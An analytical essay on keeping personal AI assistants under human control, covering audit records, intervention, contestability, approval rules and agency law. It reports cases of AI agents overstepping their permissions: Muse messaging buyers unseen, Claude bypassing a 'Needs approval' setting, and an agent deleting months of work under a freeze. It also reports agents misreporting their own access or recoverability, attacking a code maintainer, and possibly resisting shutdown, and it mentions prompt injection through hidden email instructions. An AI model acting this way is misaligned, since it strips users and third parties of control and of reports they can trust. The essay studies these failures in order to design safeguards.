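A user can read a list of actions and still miss a pattern. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's assistant declines meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would have objected, but no single entry would have alerted her. A useful record must therefore also summarise whom the assistant has turned away, paid or written to.

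Other people need different information. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that developers need the detailed sequence of steps and errors, while auditors need the permissions and the version of the rules that applied. A third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. Giving everyone the full log would expose private messages and passwords, so Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of one record, linked by an identifier for each action. Usman, the buyer who came for the keyboard, would have needed to know only that software had written "Yep, I'm here!", that it was acting for Robb, and how to reach a person.

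The user also needs to know why the assistant acted. An assistant's own account may be wrong, as with Muse, so the explanation should draw on a record that the surrounding software made at the time.

Developers seem to have made more progress on keeping records than on the other requirements. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical or governance documents. Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly described monitoring or activity records, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before an important action, 2 a way to repair the effects and 1 a way to challenge what the agent had done.

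These figures are limited because one person did the main coding, the sample favoured technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public. Research papers also have little reason to discuss complaints procedures. But the gap between 37 and 1 is large, and users have very little control if they can read a perfect record of a purchase but could not prevent it and cannot dispute it.

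### Intervention: four ways to step in

A person can intervene in an assistant's work in several ways, and each depends on something different.

- Correcting means changing an instruction or a detail while the assistant carries on, as in "not the 6 am flight". It works only if the assistant applies the correction to everything it does afterwards. Robb's instruction to stop giving out his address failed on this point.
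- Pausing means suspending the work so that it can resume later. This is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, and a reserved fare may expire.
- Taking over means that the person finishes the job. They need to know exactly how far the assistant has got, and they need the skill to continue, which they may have lost through lack of practice.
- Stopping means ending the task. It prevents new actions but doesn't undo old ones, and it can leave things half done. Someone who stops an assistant between signing a new phone contract and cancelling the old one may pay for both.

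For each of these, the person needs both ability and authority. Ability includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it, with adequate tools and enough time. Authority means that the system's design and the relevant rules assign the decision to that person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The rule is meant to protect people from becoming scapegoats. If a car alerts its driver at the last second before a crash, the driver has full authority to steer but hardly any ability to avoid the crash, so holding them fully responsible would be unfair.

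On the evening of the sale, Robb had the authority to step in but lacked the ability, because he did not know about Usman. By this rule, he bears little responsibility for failing to step in, though he may bear some for granting the permission.

Conversely, a provider's engineer may be able to read a user's session and halt it within seconds without having the right to decide which hotel the user stays in. The wording "the user or someone else" in the version for assistants leaves open who should hold which powers. One sensible division would let the provider stop an assistant that is causing harm but leave corrections to the user.

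*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing a person's part in an automated decision by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A reviewer may have the formal power to overrule a system without meeting any of the other criteria.

The assistant can't wait for a person at every step. Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate checks where an action is important and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where it affects people other than the user. A designer who thought only about the user's convenience would probably forget the last of these. (How well users do this job with the interfaces they have is a matter for the next section.)

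### Contestability: how designers learn which reasons matter

The version for assistants does not include contestability, meaning a way for people to object that the assistant acted wrongly and get an answer. The requirement still follows from the two conditions. Tracing calls for a person who can answer for what the assistant did, which means little unless someone is entitled to ask that person for an explanation.

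The argument from tracking is less obvious. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, start from the fact that a system can't respond to the relevant reasons unless its designers know, or it can learn, which reasons are relevant. They argue that nobody can know this completely in advance, basing this on the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that after each action, a program reasoning in formal logic had to either recheck every fact it held, which was hopelessly slow, or risk missing one that had changed.

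The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the puzzle into a story. A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. It has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and is starting another proof about the wheels when the bomb goes off.

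Kuilman and colleagues think designers are in a similar position. They have to choose what a system should take into account, and they will leave out something important or include far too much. The world also changes after they have chosen. A navigation system once directed drivers through Californian wildfires, on roads that would have been good choices on another day.

Today's language models would probably notice the bomb, so the argument now applies mainly to reasons that are private to one user or too recent for a model to have learned.

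Designers who missed some of these reasons can learn of them when somebody objects to what a system did. Kuilman and colleagues suggest looking for the fault in the context (the information the system works with), the goal it pursues, or saliency (the features and patterns it can pick out). Any of these faults could have led to Usman's complaint, and each would need a different repair. Perhaps Muse had no information about where Robb was, perhaps its goal was to keep buyers interested, or perhaps it had all the information it needed but didn't treat a stranger's visit as important.

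They insist that a challenge must lead to a change in the system where one is needed. They also want designers to decide on the change, because an automatic process for handling objections would have to identify which ones were relevant, and that would raise the frame problem again.

Challenges give designers valuable evidence about relevant reasons, but only from the people who make them. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal against a decision, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. Designers also need to seek out people who stay silent. A challenge doesn't show how much weight its reason deserves. For example, a seller may want an assistant to keep their address private, while a buyer wants to know where they are going.

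The idea that people should be able to contest automated decisions predates these assistants. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, examined the right to human intervention in data protection law and found it insufficient. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. People may lack the information they need to use the right, and the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concluded that designers should build in ways to contest decisions at every stage of a system's life. At the very least, users and third parties should be able to obtain human intervention effectively.

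Alfrink and colleagues developed this into a broad account in 2022. They argue that contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions through an orderly exchange between the people a decision affects and the people who control the system. Their paper was the only document in Shi and DiFranzo's audit that clearly described a route for challenges, and it concerned AI in general rather than any particular agent.

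*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues for defining contestability much more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision about them be revoked. This definition is easier to test and suits a dispute over a single purchase. But it leaves out what Kuilman and colleagues care about most, because a provider could revoke one bad decision after another without ever changing the assistant that makes them.

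### Why contestability is not intervention done late

Contesting an assistant's action differs from intervening in who may do it. Only people with authority over the assistant should be able to intervene. Usman should not have been able to halt Robb's assistant or change its instructions, but he had every right to challenge what it had told him.

Intervention and contestation also differ in the role of reasons. A user can stop their own assistant on a whim, but a challenge claims that an action was wrong and calls for a reply that addresses the claim. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the European right to contest automated decisions amounts to more than human intervention or general opposition to a result. Contestation also differs from what researchers call recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different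 one (*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026). For example, a buyer whose offer falls below the seller's minimum seeks recourse by asking how much more to pay. If the assistant applied the wrong minimum, the buyer has grounds to contest the decision.

People can challenge a rule before anyone applies it, so timing doesn't distinguish intervention from contestability either. Baum and colleagues want the user's written instructions to be open to challenge by other reasonable people. Before being refused a meeting, a student could object to a rule that lets an assistant decline meetings at short notice.

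Finally, a challenge can succeed even when it is too late to intervene. Usman could not get his evening back, but he could have received an honest explanation and perhaps some compensation. He also did not need to know how Muse worked in order to object. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites the philosopher Joel Walmsley, who argues that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system made it.

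The practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. The reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and the provider must not be able to choose which cases they hear.

### An illustration: a trip and a phone contract

The following example is an invented illustration. Ines gives her assistant 900 euros to book a short trip to Lisbon and renew her phone contract. Kuilman and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently specify the duties of a general-purpose assistant, but two errands are manageable. Her domain might look like this:

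| Type of action | The assistant's duties |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Compare flights, hotels and phone plans; make reservations that Ines can cancel for free; negotiate with her current phone company |
| Required | Count the full cost of a contract's minimum term towards the 900 euros; ask Ines before any payment or binding agreement; tell the people it deals with that it is an AI acting for her; keep her old phone service running until the new one works |
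| Forbidden | Commit more than 900 euros in total; take out credit; reveal her budget to sellers; share her passport details with anyone who doesn't need them for the booking; invent rival offers |

The rule about the minimum term matters because a plan with a lower monthly price can cost more in total. Suppose the trip costs 540 euros. A 12-month phone plan at 25 euros a month adds 300, for a total of 840. A 24-month plan at 18 euros a month adds 432, for a total of 972. A payment card with a 900-euro limit would not block the longer plan, because the phone company charges only 18 euros in the first month. The software therefore has to calculate the whole commitment before the assistant agrees to anything.

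A testable transparency requirement is that Ines sees the seller, the dates, the full cost, the cancellation terms and her remaining budget before each payment or agreement. The provider could test this by showing the screen for the 18-euro plan to 100 people who have never seen it. At least 95 should be able to say that the plan commits Ines to 432 euros and whether she can cancel it.

For intervention, the requirement could be that nothing reaches a seller more than two seconds after Ines presses "stop", and that she then gets a list of what the assistant has agreed to and left unfinished. Testers could press the button at random moments in 1,000 trial runs with simulated sellers. They should check the sellers' records rather than rely on the assistant's own report, which might repeat its mistakes.

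For contestability, Ines and anyone the assistant dealt with should be able to challenge an action by quoting its reference number. Someone who had no part in the matter reads the record and replies with reasons within five working days. If the challenge is justified, the reply includes a correction or remedy. The provider also records whether it will change the assistant. An auditor could test this with 20 planted complaints, 10 of them justified and some from people without an account. All 20 should get a reasoned reply on time, and the 10 justified ones should succeed.

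Transparency and intervention soon conflict. The assistant chooses a noon flight for Ines that costs 40 euros more than one at 6 am, because she has missed two early flights before. It has made eight such choices, and if the full reasons for each take three minutes to read, she needs 24 minutes to read them all, but the airline will hold the fare for only 15. If she sees only the price and the dates, she can decide in time, but she won't find out that the assistant has misjudged her based on flights she missed because of a train strike.

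Kuilman and colleagues describe the general problem with an assistant that acts on what its user would want on reflection. Such an assistant is harder to understand than one that follows the user's current wishes. Checking its reasoning takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save, but without checking, the user is less able to intervene.

A reasonable compromise is to show Ines everything she can't undo, and one line on each guess about her that raised the price, such as "40 euros extra to avoid an early start". The assistant puts its other reasons in the record. She will then discover some mistakes only after she has paid, when she can challenge them but may not get her money back.

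Contestability can also conflict with the duty to keep the user's budget private. Suppose the phone company complains that the assistant claimed to have a rival offer that didn't exist. The record that would settle the matter also shows the most the user was willing to pay. An independent reviewer could read the whole record and tell the company only whether the offer was real.

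## Control as supervision by the user

Most products and much regulation rest on a simpler idea of control than tracking and tracing. The user sees what the assistant plans to do, approves the steps that matter, and can stop the rest. On this view, Matt Robb would have kept control of his keyboard sale if one message had reached his phone, asking whether the assistant should send his address to a man called Usman who wanted to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 that night.

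That message illustrates the main argument for supervision. Robb could have answered it in seconds, and nobody else knew as well as he did whether he would be at home. Designers can't list every private reason in advance, but a user who sees a proposed action can often tell that something is wrong with it, even for a reason they would never have thought to write down. When the reasons don't settle a choice, such as between a cheap flight and a convenient one, supervision leaves it to the user, who would have to get up at four in the morning for the cheap one.

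Supervision is also fairly easy to test. A tester can count the purchases that went through without approval, or time how long the assistant takes to stop after the user presses the stop button. It is harder to measure whether an assistant responds to its user's distant reasons. A regulator can write "ask before every payment" into a rule, and a company can show that it complied. Supervision also leaves the decision with the person whose money and address are at stake.

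Supervision gives users meaningful control only if they examine what the assistant proposes before they approve it. A soldier who fires just because a light came on has also, in a sense, given approval, but without checking the target.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role each leaves to the user. They imagine an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and handles the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

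| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Reads the reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
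| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on something important | Approve or reject, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report without consulting anyone | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a simple one run unattended. A provider therefore needs more than an improved model to justify dropping approval requests.

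Real products mix the levels. A Muse user can take over the browser like a collaborator, acts as an approver for purchases, and is nearly an observer for anything covered by "Allow Always". Robb thought he was an approver, but where his address was concerned he was an observer, and he didn't know there was anything to observe. Assigning a level to each type of action is probably more useful than assigning one to the whole assistant.

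The difference between an approver and an observer can also be small. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. They leave open how to prevent careless approvals, how an agent can tell which actions are important enough to ask about, and how to stop an agent with bad aims from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

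"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. An evaluator would run the agent on some tasks without a user, then increase user involvement until the agent reached a set success rate. This test seems to confuse autonomy with competence. If two agents gave the user no say, the one that failed its tasks would get a lower autonomy rating than the one that succeeded.

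### Features that support supervision

A role means little if the screen doesn't let the user perform it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six patterns in their interfaces:

- **Visible thoughts, plans and actions.** The user can follow the agent's steps and stated reasons, live or afterwards. The stated reasons may not match what actually produced the behaviour, and too much detail can overwhelm the reader.
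- **Transfer of control.** The user can interrupt the agent or take over its work. Designers have to decide what happens to a step that is already under way.
- **Watch mode.** On a banking site or in an email account, the agent requires the user's direct supervision and collects less information from the screen. But a person can watch a screen while thinking about something else.
- **Rules the user can set.** A user might require approval for any message to a stranger. The agent may misread a vague rule, or word its requests in a way that nudges the user to say yes.
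- **Memory the user can inspect and edit.** The user can correct a false inference, such as a supposed dislike of early flights. This helps only if people can find the memory, which a company could bury deep in a settings menu.
- **A visible sandbox.** A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Many systems show that the agent is in one, but few show whether it is still secure.

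Several countries already require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and Feng, Kim and colleagues think the law could require these features too. They would start with the ones that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's thoughts because users like to see them, so it makes more sense to require developers to show the condition of the sandbox.

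Laws can require a stop button, but it is harder to ensure that the button works. *Safety and approvals*, the guide to the Work agent from the French AI company Mistral, warns that the button may not stop an action that is already running. It tells users to treat an action as done if it has reached an outside system. Requiring approval before an action therefore gives users much more control than letting them interrupt it.

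### How commercial agents handle permission

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Cowork desktop agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode and agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex, which works on a user's computer. They gave each agent tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under every available permission setting. Then they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

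The agents tended towards one of two extremes. Some repeatedly asked the user for approval. ChatGPT in chat mode, for example, required it for every action that fell under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give it in advance. The usual alternative was to have an AI model review the actions, which spared users the interruptions but gave them little insight into the model's decisions or control over them. Codex at least had an explicit setting for this review, which was off by default but applied to every tool in the session once switched on.

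The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The inference bypassed the user's choice to decide each case personally, although an unsent draft does little harm and someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one. The user could prevent such inferences only by blocking the tool altogether.

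Withdrawing permission could be difficult too. Users couldn't revoke Cowork's access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permissions to set. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI has said that the agent asks before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI trained the model to ask but gave users no setting that enforces it.

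Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 designs for permission systems, mostly from academic research. Many aimed to demand little effort from the user, to state permissions with mathematical precision, or to enforce them with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Companies can't solve this by setting one policy for everyone. A rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines would block a customer of a specialist travel agency, and would still be too permissive for someone who never wants to send them.

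Enforcement by code matters because a model can ignore an instruction. UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries*, a set of course slides, analyses a case in which an AI agent destroyed months of its user's work. The user had ordered a freeze, but only in words, and nobody saw the exact change before it ran. The agent then wrongly reported that the work could not be restored. The slides recommend code that rejects forbidden requests, and approvals that each cover only one exact change.

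Tying approval to the details of an action also helps with everyday tasks. In an example from AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a guide for developers, permission to send a draft to a named colleague doesn't cover sending the same text to an outside mailing list. The software should compare the action it is about to take with the one the user approved, and ask again if anything important has changed.

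Standing permissions are harder to describe clearly, partly because the same words mean different things in different products. "Always allow" lasts for one session in Mistral's agent, while Muse users can choose how long a permission lasts. AI Engineer describes a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman in which 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant. Some participants misunderstood what a permission covered or assumed that a continuing rule would expire. Robb's mistake therefore doesn't look like one reviewer's carelessness.

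Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a menu with three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, reviews its own actions and asks when needed, or carries on with no checks. The mode names are clearer than a label like "Needs approval" that hides an automatic review, but a single mode for everything doesn't suit an assistant that both compares prices and spends money.

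### Approvals in Muse and Dots

Users must approve every purchase Muse makes, even if they have given it standing permission for other actions, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said in The Indian Express' *'User should always be in control'* that sending something on a user's behalf will also always require explicit approval. Yet in the keyboard sale, Muse sent buyers messages that Robb had never seen. That is consistent with Shah's promise only if one tap on "Allow Always" counts as explicit approval of every later message.

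Shah also said that Muse starts cautiously and may act on its own more often as it learns what a user wants. But a seller who has approved 20 replies about a keyboard's condition hasn't indicated whether they would approve one that contains their address. AI Engineer argues that past approvals should never silently widen an agent's authority. Muse could use what it has learned to make better proposals, and ask the user before acting on its own more often.

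Meta doesn't rely on approvals alone. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) expects Muse to make mistakes and sometimes to be attacked through the data it reads, such as an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's files. Meta therefore designed Sentinel, the program that checks Muse's actions, so that Muse can't override it. This protects users when Muse exceeds its permissions, but not when they have granted it too many permissions.

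Meta also suggests that users ask Muse what it has access to. In September, the journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had seen messages on his Mac without his permission, and that when he asked how, it told him it was syncing notifications. Meta replied that reading messages requires several permissions that even a bug couldn't bypass, and that Muse's explanation was wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. What happened on Aten's Mac remains unclear, but if Meta is right, users can't learn what Muse has access to just by asking it.

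On 2 October, Apple said it would add controls to the Mac's operating system because AI agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, the Los Angeles Times reported. Apple didn't name Muse or any other agent. An operating system is a good place for such controls because it can block an assistant's access to files regardless of what the assistant's provider intended. But it can't do much about an assistant that runs in the cloud and sends messages from the user's online accounts.

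OpenAI promises that Dots will check before important actions, and its other products suggest how it thinks about approvals. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, but the agent's builder can alter this. The builder may not be the person whose account the agent uses. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings for connected apps control when ChatGPT may read or act but don't change the access that the other service grants. A careful user therefore has two sets of permissions to check.

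OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users to connect only the apps they need and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." This is sound advice, but handling everything is much of the appeal of a personal assistant.

### What European law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Oversight measures should fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

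Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to most personal assistants. The Act's high-risk category covers safety-related AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Answering email and selling a keyboard aren't on the list. An assistant offered by its provider for screening job applicants could be covered. Even then, the article is written for organisations that assign people to oversee a system. The Act defines a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under their own authority, except people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

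The article is still a useful checklist, but its requirements are hard to meet in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role.

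An assistant's user meets some of these conditions better than many professionals do. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. Australian officials approved automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. By contrast, a user won't be disciplined for rejecting their assistant's hotel booking, and has good reason to want the right hotel.

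Information is a bigger problem, because users delegate tasks partly to avoid following them. The user's intentions are also less reliable when somebody else bears the risk, because the user's supervision protects third parties only as much as the user cares to protect them. Robb had a strong interest in protecting his address, but a less obliging seller might have cared very little whether Usman made a wasted trip.

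The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to excuse a defective system. It wants organisations to treat a system as if it were acting autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. By that standard, a provider shouldn't count a purchase as supervised merely because the user tapped "approve".

### When an assistant should ask

An assistant has to decide when a question is worth interrupting the user. Eric Horvitz considered this problem in his 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. His program LookOut read emails and helped put meetings in a calendar. According to AI Engineer, it weighed its uncertainty about what the user wanted against the benefit of helping and the cost of interrupting. It could help, ask, wait or do nothing.

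Researchers call a system's ability to vary who makes each decision adjustable autonomy. A framework from 2002, which the guide AI Engineer also describes, bases this choice on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to reply and how much harm waiting would do. The assistant can sometimes postpone the deadline for a decision. In one of the guide's examples, a hold on a meeting room expires in 15 minutes, but the user won't review it for 75 minutes. If the user has authorised extensions, the assistant can extend the hold by two hours at no charge and leave the decision to the user.

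Comparing expected losses gives a simple rule for when an assistant should ask its user before acting. Let p be the chance that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, d the chance that the user catches an error when asked, and c the burden on the user of being asked.

- If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L.
- If it asks, the user pays c and still suffers the errors they miss, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

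Asking is cheaper when c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L is less than (1 − p)L. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides gives the rule:

**Ask when d(1 − p)L > c.**

The rule assumes that an error costs nothing once the user catches it, and that the user never rejects a correct action by mistake.

Suppose an assistant is about to make a booking. It has a 95% chance of being right, a mistake would cost $300, and asking the user first costs $2 in time and annoyance. If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected loss is 0.05 × $300 = $15. If the user catches every error (d = 1), asking saves that $15 and costs $2, so the assistant should ask.

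Now suppose the user approves almost by reflex and catches only one error in ten, so that d = 0.1. Asking saves 0.1 × $15 = $1.50 but costs $2, which raises the total expected cost from $15 to $15.50. Under the rule, the assistant should no longer ask.

The approval request no longer offers much protection, but the booking is as risky as before, and the user loses about $15 on average whether or not the assistant asks. A designer who finds that d is 0.1 needs to change something else rather than let the assistant go ahead without asking.

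One option is to make errors easier to catch. If highlighting the dates and the total price on the screen raised d to 0.5, asking would save $7.50 on average and still cost $2. Reducing the possible loss may work better. If the assistant chose a booking with free cancellation and a mistake then cost only $10, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents, so asking would cost more than it saved even if the user caught every error.

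The rule compares only asking and acting, but sometimes the assistant should leave the job to the user. Suppose a correct booking saves the user $5 worth of effort. The expected benefit of booking is then 0.95 × $5 = $4.75, far less than the expected loss of $15. With a fully attentive user, asking before booking is worth $4.75 − $2 = $2.75. With the inattentive user, asking and acting each lose more than $10 on average, so the assistant should leave the booking to the user.

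The numbers in the rule are uncertain, especially p. With d at 0.1, the answer changes back to "ask" if the chance of being right falls from 95% to 93%. A language model's confidence in its own plan is unlikely to be that accurate, so a provider should estimate p from its records of similar actions. The provider also has to measure d, ideally in experiments, by planting errors in approval requests and counting how many of the errors users catch.

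The values of d and c are not fixed either. If each trivial question makes the user a little less attentive to the next one, its burden is greater than the few seconds it takes to answer. An assistant that asks about every email may use up the attention its user will need when it asks about their address. The loss L also needs to include harm to third parties such as Usman, who lost an evening while Robb suffered little more than a bad rating.

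## Control as authority granted under agency law

Agency law grew out of arrangements in which people relied on helpers they couldn't watch. A merchant who sent a captain to trade in a distant port could not approve each sale, so he limited what the captain could agree to and relied on the captain's duty to put the merchant's interests first. If similar rules worked for personal AI assistants, a user's control would depend more on the authority they gave the assistant and the duties that came with it than on how carefully they read approval requests.

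### How agency law works

A principal is someone who has another person act for them, and an agent is the person who agrees to do it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law that courts give great weight but aren't bound by. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Control here means the right to give instructions, which the principal has even when not watching the agent.

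Suppose Clara moves abroad and asks her friend Tomas to sell her car for at least 5,000 euros. His actual authority covers whatever he reasonably believes she wants, given what she has said and done. It includes small necessary steps, such as placing an advertisement, but not accepting 4,800 euros. He has to interpret her instructions sensibly and sometimes ask what she meant.

Apparent authority depends on what Clara leads other people to believe. If she tells a buyer that Tomas is handling the sale but doesn't mention the minimum price, the buyer may reasonably think Tomas can accept 4,800. Clara may then have to honour the deal and recover the difference from Tomas.

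Tomas also owes Clara several duties:

- **Obedience:** he stays within his authority and follows her lawful instructions.
- **Disclosure:** he tells her what she would want to know, such as that a second buyer has offered 5,500.
- **Loyalty:** he takes no secret commission, doesn't help the buyer against her, and doesn't use her private information for his own ends.
- **Care:** he handles the sale as competently as people in his position normally do.

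Loyalty makes short instructions safe. Without it, Clara would have to forbid every way Tomas could profit at her expense, and she would surely miss some.

Clara can revoke Tomas's authority whenever she likes. His authority also ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise she no longer wants the sale. But a buyer who hasn't heard about the revocation may still be able to rely on his authority.

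An AI assistant is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement says that "at present" computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems and possible rules, without arguing that courts should apply it directly to software.

### The problems of delegation that carry over

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't be sure beforehand that the AI agent can do this. Afterwards they can count the profit, but it is much harder to find out whether the AI agent cheated customers to make it. A duty of disclosure would help, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

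The instruction also leaves much open, including what to sell, to whom and by what methods. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. He also cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that agents could use a power for more purposes than they are permitted to. This applies well to permission screens, which record the power a user grants but usually include little about its purpose. A user who connects an email account, for example, gives the assistant the power to write to anyone about anything, but presumably wants it to write only to certain people for certain reasons.

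Loyalty is a problem even if an AI assistant has no interests of its own. It can still deceive users or use confidential information in ways they never asked for, and the company that builds it has commercial interests. Kolt also finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents do pursue their own interests.

The last problem is further delegation. Human agents can normally pass work to a subagent only if they have reason to believe the principal agrees, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An AI agent can create helpers in seconds, or hire a person online. Kolt asks whether these helpers should report to the user or only to the AI agent that appointed them. The answer also matters when the user intervenes, because stopping the AI agent may not stop its helpers.

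### Why the usual remedies work less well

Principals control human agents with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. A commission would give Tomas a reason to hold out for a good price, but a language model has no use for money. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's point that making an AI program care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, and a bonus wouldn't help a model handle a situation its training didn't prepare it for.

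AI assistants are hard to monitor because of the speed and scale at which they act. Developers can have a second AI system monitor the first, as Meta does with Sentinel. Kolt thinks this is promising but warns that the monitor may share the weaknesses of the system it checks, and that people may rely too much on both.

Fines, lost licences and a bad reputation don't deter software either. A user can still revoke an agent's authority, although Kolt notes that switching off an AI agent could be expensive when much depends on it, and that some systems might resist. These problems matter less when the agent is only helping someone sell a keyboard. Matt Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, according to the Los Angeles Times. Doing so can limit an agent's future access, but in the same report Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said there is "no taking back" data an agent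 has already seen.

Kolt proposes three principles to fill the gaps. The first, inclusivity, means that AI agents should serve wider interests as well as those of their users. This is hard to reconcile with the loyalty that agency law requires, and Kolt does not settle whose interests should count.

Kolt is more concrete about visibility and discusses identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time tracking of what agents do, activity logs, and better access for outside auditors.

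In assigning liability, Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He warns against simply copying the rule that ties a principal's liability to their degree of control over the agent, because people could then escape liability by giving up control. A more useful rule in the Restatement makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt would apply a similar rule to the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

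### The authority envelope

*Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark in March 2026 by Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, starts with the case of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Matplotlib code library. After Shambaugh rejected a contribution from an AI agent, the agent researched him and published a post attacking him as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi worries that granting AI legal personhood would give people a formal way to make this excuse, which he calls "responsibility laundering".

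He proposes that every AI agent act within an authority envelope, which sets out what the agent may do, to whom, where, with what data and under what constraints, and when it must stop or consult its owner. Permission to "use email" is too vague. An acceptable envelope would allow certain kinds of message to particular recipients for stated purposes.

A publicly named person, the "human-of-record", authorises the limits within which the AI agent may act and answers for what it does, even if it becomes able to act outside them. This person can pause or disable the agent at any time, and each of the agent's actions can be traced back to them.

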